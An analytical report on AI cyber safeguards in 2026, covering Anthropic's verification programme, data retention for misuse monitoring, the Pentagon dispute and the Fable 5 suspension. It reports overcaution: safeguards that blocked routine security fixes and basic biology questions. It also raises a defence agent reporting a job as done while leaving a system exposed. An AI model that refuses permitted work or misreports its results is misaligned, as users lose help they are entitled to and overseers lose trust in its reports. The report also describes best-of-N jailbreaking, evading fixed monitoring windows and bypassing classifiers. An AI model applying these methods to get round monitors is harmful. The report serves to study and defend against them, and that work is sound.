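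Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an older version of its programme page, gave a target waiting time of seven business days for a decision or a request for more information. The target is now two days for the Defense tier and two weeks for Red Team, though Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand.

Several applicants have described quick approvals. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon. van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, reports completing the process the same day a filter interrupted a coding session. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, approval took a few days. All three accounts come from people who succeeded, so they are weak evidence of the typical applicant's experience.

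Anthropic can also narrow or revoke the exemption, which covers only the uses the applicant described, according to its approval letter from September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). There seems to be no public account of a member losing access for misuse. A company could lose access by accident, however, because exceeding the user limit for its tier in Anthropic's developer console removes access from all its workspaces there until it is back within the limit.

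In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an individual developer asked Claude Code to look for simple security improvements in a product. Claude Code found a flaw that could be fixed with one line, but a safeguard then stopped the work. The developer objected to handing over an ID, giving up exemptions from data retention and waiting days for permission to protect a service they already controlled. GLM-5.3, running on servers in the EU, confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

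Anthropic says its general models can review code and fix known problems without special approval, so part of this looks like a false positive. But Anthropic tells people to apply for approval if their work includes proving that a flaw is exploitable. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also says, more bluntly, that the general models' safeguards "block most cyber work". A developer who wants to find, confirm and repair one flaw can move from permitted work into work that needs approval without noticing. The post received more than 500 points on the technology forum Hacker News, according to KIberblick, which advises its readers to keep an alternative model ready.

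Small firms also face formal eligibility requirements. A small security-testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof can still apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier, but it needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent client work. A new firm or a lone tester can't meet these conditions, however competent. Firms also need separate approval to use the models in client work, which takes about a week. OpenAI excludes security services for outside customers from ordinary Daybreak access and directs firms to a partner programme.

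O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that this favours companies that can afford compliance, although those companies depend on open-source software whose maintainers can't afford it. The criticism is only partly fair, because maintainers can apply for Blue or Defense without a corporate contract, but it applies better to GPT-6 Cyber itself.

### Do refusals help attackers?

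Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage because attackers can use models without safeguards. The developer who turned to GLM-5.3 makes the same point, and KIberblick reports that the FBI said attackers prefer models without safeguards.

Hugging Face's experience shows a defender blocked by safeguards at a bad moment, but it doesn't show criminals choosing an open-weight model. When the company published its report, it didn't know which model the attackers had used. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, which the independent evaluator METR investigated in August 2026.

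The argument depends on open-weight models being good enough for attackers, and for some attacks they clearly are. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do real offensive work against widely used software for roughly $1,000 a time, and a filter on Claude can't stop attackers from using GLM-5.3 this way.

Open-weight models are still weaker than the best commercial ones, though. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated for the research group Epoch AI that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the group's cybersecurity index, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The lag seems shorter in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at 93 days in December, using different tests and a different open model.

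Epoch's estimate dates from October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised it in *The Epoch Brief*. Six to seven months earlier, around March or April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. Open-weight models may therefore already be approaching Mythos Preview's level, although similar scores on an index don't guarantee similar skill at every kind of attack.

Open-weight models lag behind the newest models, which gives defenders an advantage only if they can use the newest models and attackers can't. Without safeguards, both sides would have the newest models. If safeguards blocked everyone, both sides would have to use open-weight models, and defenders would lose a better tool without falling behind attackers. Trusted access lets approved defenders use the newest models while attackers wait for open-weight ones to catch up. Refusals mainly favour attackers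 when a defender has neither an approved account nor a usable open-weight model.

Campbell and colleagues expect organisations' internal rules to keep many defenders on models with safeguards. A company that bans Chinese models has weaker open-weight models to choose from. On Raschka's general measure, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An automated defence agent may also be unable to reword a request or switch models when a filter blocks it. Campbell and colleagues worry that such an agent could leave a system exposed while reporting the job as done, though they didn't test this.

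For security teams that can get approval, the wait usually takes up a small part of their six-to-seven-month lead. Two days is about 1% of it, and two weeks is about 7%. But two days is far too long during a break-in, so a team has to apply before it needs the help.

Defenders have made some use of their lead. Claims Journal reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these have a critical or high severity rating so far. The figures come from Anthropic and don't show how many of the flaws have been fixed. Once attackers get equally good models, they could find any that remain.

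Defenders also lose their lead if attackers can get past the safeguards on the newest models or steal an approved account. Honest users would then put up with refusals and get little protection in return. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledged that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-class models, and that making them precise as well was a major challenge. Until someone does, the benefit to defenders depends largely on how many of them can get approval, because a maintainer who has to wait for an equivalent open-weight model gets it on the same day as attackers.

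## Data retention for misuse monitoring and the objections of business customers

A provider that can't tell from one request whether a user means harm can look at the user's earlier requests. To do that it must keep them, but many businesses insist on zero data retention. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its strongest models. By September it was again offering zero retention to some customers, while it built a system meant to satisfy both the need for monitoring and customers' objections to retention.

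### Misuse spread over many requests

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of getting an answer, even though the filter stops about 99% of the messages.

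A provider could catch this by counting the blocked requests from each account, without storing any text. An attack split into steps that look harmless is harder to catch. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

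Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each of these three questions has an 80% chance of being asked by an attacker and a 5% chance of being asked by any other user. Seeing one of the questions raises the chance that the account is an attacker's from 0.01% to about 0.16%, which is far too low to act on. Seeing all three raises it to about 29%, if other users ask them independently.

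A security team might make several requests that look suspicious together but are part of its normal work, so somebody would have to read the conversations to find out what was going on. Monitoring that looks for patterns across requests therefore tends to require storing conversations and letting a person read them, both of which business customers dislike.

### Why businesses want zero retention

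Banks, hospitals and law firms hold other people's confidential information, often under rules about who may see it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that when a company adds another vendor to store its data, it must notify all its customers, update contracts, and meet internal requirements for storing and auditing the data. Some rules also cover the individuals who read the data. Someone reviewing a flagged conversation may see privileged legal material or a drug-safety report, and many companies need that reviewer to be one of their own trained staff.

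A promise not to train on retained data doesn't resolve business customers' objections to retention. Anthropic made such a promise in June and said it would use the data only for safety, according to the Free Press Journal. But a law firm that is forbidden to show a client's file to outsiders breaks that obligation by sharing the file, whatever the recipient does with it. Stored data can also leak from the provider's systems later.

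OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, and customers need its approval for zero retention. The 2026 dispute was over whether such exemptions should cover the most capable models.

### The 30-day rule and the first objections

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June, the day the company released Fable 5. It required prompts and outputs on Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offered those models. Consumer users noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Businesses with zero retention could keep it on older Claude models but had to give it up wherever they wanted to use the new ones.

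Anthropic tried to limit who could read the data. By default, none of its staff can. A small group of approved reviewers can get access only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags something, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Babu reported for Reuters that Anthropic deletes most of the data after 30 days but could keep flagged material for up to two years.

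*Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* (Warren, The Verge, 10 June) reported that Fable 5 was missing from the list of models in Microsoft's internal version of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. Microsoft's lawyers were examining the retention terms, mainly because of concerns about customer data and confidential information, and hadn't decided whether to clear the model. Staff could still use the other Claude models, which had zero retention. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Microsoft didn't comment.

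Microsoft was meanwhile selling Fable 5 to its own customers. This was not necessarily hypocritical, because each customer could decide whether to expose its own data, whereas Microsoft's staff might have exposed data belonging to others.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests abstract reasoning in AI models, needs to keep its questions secret because its tests are only useful if the models haven't seen them. It therefore requires zero-retention agreements from every provider whose models it tests. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under the new rule, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists scores for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The foundation still has its requirement, so Anthropic presumably gave it acceptable terms eventually.

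Some customers may have supported the 30-day rule, but none of those quoted in Anthropic's announcement defends it. They praise the system that Anthropic designed as an alternative. Anthropic says the businesses it consulted "generally understood" the value of retention, though many found it difficult to use models that required it. Customers can also understand why a provider wants their data without agreeing to hand it over.

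In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one, but called retention "essential" for catching attacks that span several requests. Its main competitor announced the following week that it wouldn't adopt such a rule.

### Monitoring without the provider's staff

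OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1. Both systems let software look for patterns across stored conversations without letting the provider's staff read them.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
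|---|---|---|
| Where conversations sit | On infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this option |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| Where alerts go | Full alert to the customer; category and severity to OpenAI | To the customer |
| Who reviews an alert | The customer, though OpenAI can act on the category and severity | The customer, if it chooses fully automated monitoring |
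| Who pays | The customer must set up storage for the zero-retention version; OpenAI's announcement gives no price | Anthropic charges nothing; the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer |

In OpenAI's system, each request goes through the existing automated checks. The conversation then goes into the encrypted store, where software compares it with related ones. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and decides whether to restrict the account. The customer investigates using its own records. It can appeal by sending OpenAI the relevant conversations, which is the only way OpenAI's staff would normally see them. The exception is images that appear to show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report them.

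Anthropic's system analyses a rolling window of the customer's traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login credentials. It sends alerts directly to the customer's security team. Customers can adopt the storage, key and review options separately, so a company that chooses only to store its own data may still be subject to review by Anthropic's staff.

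Software can't find patterns in text it can't decrypt, so the customer's keys have to decrypt the conversations somewhere. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses two technologies that could make this safer. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't look into. Remote attestation lets the customer check which program is running there before releasing a key. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, presumably because every update changes the program the customer has checked.

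Anthropic slightly overstates the result when it describes it as complete privacy, "the same as a zero data retention policy." Under zero retention, the provider's safety system leaves no stored conversations, but here they are stored in the customer's cloud account, and someone who broke into it could read them. Many businesses will accept that risk, since they already keep equally sensitive records there. Wells Fargo's security chief, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, said the bank got "exactly what we asked for". Help Net Security cautions that the companies Anthropic consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers.

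### Can customers police themselves?

How well a customer reviews its own alerts will depend mostly on who is misusing the model. If a thief has stolen the company's credentials, the company is a victim and has strong reason to act. A bank also has good reason to catch a dishonest employee, and already has staff who do this. They may judge alerts better than Anthropic's reviewers could. If an employee appears to be attacking a server, for example, the bank can check whether it authorised a test, which a provider can't learn from the conversation.

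The incentive is much weaker when the suspect is a paying client of the customer, as may happen when a software company builds Claude into its product. It disappears if the customer's own management is behind the misuse. An alert sent only to a company planning an attack would be worse than useless, because it would tell the company what the monitoring had detected. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI also gets a signal and can act on it, though it might have little more than a category and a severity rating to go on.

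Even honest customers need people to read the alerts. Suppose the software wrongly flags one user in 1,000 each day, and each alert takes half an hour to check. A bank with 20,000 users would get 20 false alerts a day, or ten hours of work, which it can easily staff. A law firm with ten users would get one about every 100 days, which is hardly any work, but the partner who opens it may never have seen one before or know what to look for.

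In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that OpenAI's system for detecting misuse without retaining business customers' data moves the work of investigating from the provider to the customer. Gogia thought the design was entirely feasible and that verification would be the hard part.

### What the provider can no longer see

Providers lose the most ability to detect misuse when an attack involves several customers. If an attacker asks each of the three questions from the earlier example through a different company's stolen account, each company's store contains only one innocent-looking question. A provider that held all three conversations would still have to connect the accounts, perhaps through a shared internet address, but it could at least compare the text. With separate stores, OpenAI could notice similar alerts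 from several customers at once, but only if a single question was enough to trigger an alert.

Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. If customers do this review privately, the provider will also find it harder to learn from its mistakes, because it won't know how many of its alerts were wrong unless customers tell it. Customers will probably complain if false alerts annoy them, but they may prefer to keep quiet if they find a real criminal on their staff.

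Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of its monitoring window and never argued that detection needs 30 days in particular. A patient attacker can get around any fixed window by waiting between steps until the earlier ones fall outside it.

### Zero retention in the meantime

About three weeks after calling data retention essential, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a replacement for its 30-day data store. The new system wasn't ready, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was. Anthropic still ran its real-time classifiers on these customers' requests, but the announcement said it was "not sufficient" to analyse each interaction separately and then discard the data.

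Anthropic could reasonably reply that its customers aren't equally risky. A large bank is less likely than an unknown account to be planning an attack, and would be more costly to lose, so the case for monitoring it is weaker. But one of Anthropic's main arguments for retention was that criminals steal credentials from enterprise customers, and that these thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Someone who stole an exempt bank's credentials would get the unmonitored access that Anthropic was worried about.

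The exemption undermines the claim that retention is essential for every customer. It doesn't show that retention is useless, since Anthropic may have accepted a few months of extra risk to keep important customers. Outsiders could judge that decision better if they knew how many attacks Anthropic had caught only because it had kept the data. Its announcement mentions "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse but doesn't give that number.

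OpenAI had a similar gap. When it previewed its system, it wrote that some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions, but its existing checks for zero-retention customers examined each interaction separately.

The interim arrangement now covers a third version of the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes Fable 5.2 from November, still describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as rolling out in phases from autumn 2026. The default remains to retain data for at least 30 days. Eligible organisations can use all three Fable models with zero retention for internal applications, and some companies that build products on Claude may extend this option to their business customers. Zero retention isn't available for the Mythos models, and Anthropic can withdraw the option, including in response to misuse.

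OpenAI now lists zero retention with Private Safety Processing as an option for approved customers, but it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models. It may then store their conversations encrypted, without routine human review. It may instead keep flagged conversations and have its staff read them if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand. This helps a company with a rogue employee, but it also gives a malicious company time to stop or move to another provider.

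## The US government as customer and regulator of Claude

A bank that dislikes a safeguard can negotiate or buy from another supplier. The US government can also ban a supplier from its contracts or restrict whom the supplier serves, and in 2026 it did both to Anthropic. In February the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on what the military could do with Claude. In June the Department of Commerce restricted Fable 5 because researchers had bypassed a safeguard that applied to other users.

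The two positions are compatible, because a government can want tight limits on what the public does with a powerful model and no limits set by private companies on its own forces, as it does with explosives. But a company that trains its models to withhold help in some cases may struggle to persuade the military that those models will never do so during a mission.

### Two forbidden uses

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes few restrictions on these models. A monitor recorded risk scores for prompts but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis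 of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and strikes a target by itself. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits, which existed only in the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each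 other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. In early March the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The label usually goes to companies with suspected ties to adversarial governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

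### The military's need for control

Commanders have to know in advance what their equipment will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of vital AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. A missile manufacturer doesn't choose the targets. On this view, elected officials and the courts decide what the military may do, and a company that adds its own limits takes some of that authority without answering to voters.

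Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, so the "approval role" in Michael's memo was apparently an offer to make exceptions. That offer would still understandably worry a military planner, because an officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone.

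Restrictions trained into the model are harder to predict than restrictions in a contract. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that trained restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government to let the agency use the model for its work.

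Government lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like physical hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They have a point, because testing can easily miss a rare flaw. Suppose a supplier hid a flaw that affected one prompt in 100,000. A test of 10,000 random prompts would have only about a 10% chance of triggering it, and the Pentagon would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance. If only one phrase triggered the flaw, random testing would almost certainly miss it.

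The Pentagon therefore has good reason to care about a supplier's intentions. But this applies to every AI company, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic in particular. In Lee and See's terms, the Pentagon was happy with Claude's performance but doubted Anthropic's purpose.

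### The supplier's reasons to refuse

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because of Claude's limitations. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. The company that trains and tests a model may know more about its failures than the buyer does, so its warning is useful even to a general who thinks autonomous weapons are moral.

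The surveillance limit rested more on a judgement about the law. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, a government might lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for any staff to read, and a model could compile them into a file on each person. A promise to do only what is lawful offers little protection if the law doesn't yet cover such uses.

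Companies may also decline work they think is wrong. Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said at the appeal hearing that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs.

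Both sides' best arguments support ending the contract. If the Pentagon can't depend on a supplier with limits, it should use one without them, and Anthropic was willing to lose the contract. The ban on other companies' use of Claude needs a further justification. The Pentagon's best one is that a contractor could build Claude into something the military buys, so Anthropic's limits would affect a mission anyway. The Pentagon made a similar argument in court, but Michael's memo didn't mention it, and the judge thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors. Even this argument can't justify Hegseth's original announcement, which also covered contractors' private business.

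### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" such concerns. In January he had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Rivals that signed new contracts after that order presumably accepted the language, although the California ruling gives only indirect evidence of their terms.

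OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Amodei was describing a competitor that had just won the business, so his judgment wasn't neutral, but it raises a fair question about what such a layer could do. A layer that can block lawful requests would limit the military at least as much as Anthropic's contract did, and perhaps less predictably, while one that can't would still allow lawful uses of the kind that Anthropic refused to support.

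Some employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeal.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, as the laws required, and got opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law from 2010 that covers only the military | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
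| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

The wording of the laws explains some of the difference. The 2010 law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Judge Rita Lin held in California that this means covert acts, not open disagreement about a contract. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person will "otherwise manipulate" a product's function, which gives a court more room to include a supplier's restrictions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of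 its ruling when Congress's discussions of the law suggested that it had a different threat in mind.

The wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, because both judged the same events. Lin relied on the memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and recorded no concern about its supply chain. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin thought nobody who feared sabotage would do these things.

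The appeals court thought that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. The timing fits either explanation, since Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same public statement, a day before the punishment. However, the government argued in California that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If that was the real worry, accepting the term wouldn't have removed it, which fits poorly with the appeals court's explanation.

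The Pentagon's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government concentrated on the more plausible risk of a "poisoned" replacement. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas said at the May hearing that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today." The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but going by the earlier arithmetic, it could still miss a well-hidden flaw.

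Judges often defer to the government on military questions, which probably mattered too. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented in September, said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach".

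### Where this leaves contractors

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In three major cases since 2018, the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

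For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands despite Anthropic's win in California. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had already argued that the designations were separate actions under different laws.

The label has also affected business outside the Pentagon. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the appeal decision, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A firm might do this even where the law lets it keep Claude, because separating military work from everything else is expensive and a mistake could lose it a contract. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic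 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that the decision increases contractors' uncertainty.

The dispute may also hurt the Pentagon, because a supplier that has watched it has less reason to volunteer that its model can't do a task safely. The military would then have fewer restrictions but worse information about when its systems are likely to fail.

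### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The June dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate an attack. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

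Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. This made the order very imprecise in practice, because millions of Americans who could lawfully have kept using Fable also lost access. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

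Customers had almost no warning. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no specific details of the security concern. Until then, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. Willison's script, which sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, stopped getting replies at 9:59 pm.

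Anthropic then tested whether the bypass had exposed capabilities that weaker models lacked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the attack demonstration. If so, the export controls did not keep this help from foreign attackers, who could get it from a Chinese company.

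This is strong evidence of what the researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what others might obtain with more effort. An official who believed Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos, then heard that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on its public counterpart within days, could reasonably want the model offline until somebody had investigated. An order with immediate effect and no details is harder to defend, because Anthropic was the company best placed to investigate.

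Anthropic replied that the bypass reached only the safety margin. A jailbreak that slightly weakens a filter lets through requests near the boundary, and if the margin is wide, those requests are probably harmless. A jailbreak would have to weaken the filter much more to get help with, say, a chain of working exploits. Anthropic said that all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June weakened the filter only slightly.

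However, a wide safety margin blocks more harmless behaviour, which gives researchers more harmless bypasses to find. A minister or a journalist may take each one as proof that the safeguards have failed.

### The price of getting it back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because it had few users and Anthropic knew who they were.

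The 99% figure is for one known technique, not for jailbreaks in general. Anthropic also admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more. After Fable returned, some users complained that it had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The biology complaints may have had little to do with the new classifier, since Fable's launch filters already blocked most biology.

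The new classifier prevented too little harm to justify its extra false alarms on that basis alone, because Anthropic itself said the blocked technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could do. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier's main benefit was probably that it helped persuade the government to allow Fable back. Most programmers were still better off, even before Anthropic loosened the classifier in September, because Fable was more useful to them with extra false alarms than if it had remained unavailable.

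### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a four-criteria scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or techniques |
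| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon report would score very low for capability gain.

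The draft doesn't explain how to combine the scores, and the method matters a lot. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3. A famous jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new might score 0, 2, 3 and 3, while an obscure one that unlocks Mythos-level hacking might score 3, 3, 1 and 1. Both add up to 8, but multiplying the scores gives 0 for the famous jailbreak and 9 for the obscure one, which reflects their danger much better. Capability gain will also fall as other models improve, so a jailbreak that needs an emergency response in June may not need one by December.

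For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed their severity, and to have staff monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The proposal doesn't say what score should lead a government to restrict a model. Without such a threshold, a low score wouldn't prevent another sudden order. Governments may also be reluctant to adopt a scale drafted by the companies whose products it would grade.

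Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so they can try to break both before release. It will assign technical staff to help them, provide computing power, and quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks.

Testing of this kind should help, but Anthropic's nearly two years of work with the government on pre-release testing didn't prevent the suspension. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government preview before their wider release in July. Outside researchers will keep finding bypasses after release, and developers need to know what will happen when a bypass is found. *Fable's Return and Fallout* expresses doubt that governments should intervene in releases at all, but argues that if they do, companies need a predictable process with known standards.

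### What a test can settle

The export controls lasted 18 days. Whether or not they agreed about Anthropic's motives, the government and the companies could examine the same report, see what weaker models did with the same task, and check whether the new classifier blocked the technique.

The Pentagon dispute has lasted more than nine months, partly because no test can show what a company's leaders would do in a future disagreement. Anthropic was also unlikely to accept the Pentagon's evidence, a risk assessment that Michael wrote while he was negotiating with the company. The Pentagon's rules require that assessment to come from its under secretary for intelligence. An independent assessor might have reached the same conclusion, and Anthropic would have found it harder to dismiss.

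The Pentagon can address some of its worries without relying on trust. A model on its systems stays the same until the Pentagon replaces it, so the military can test each new version and keep the old one if it dislikes the results. That is far better protection than Fable's ordinary customers had on 12 June. Keeping an old model wouldn't work indefinitely, because it would fall behind newer ones. Anthropic and the Pentagon could also accept every test result and still have their original disagreement about whether a company may refuse to let its model choose whom to kill.

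## ChatGPT and Grok: public responses to stricter and weaker safeguards

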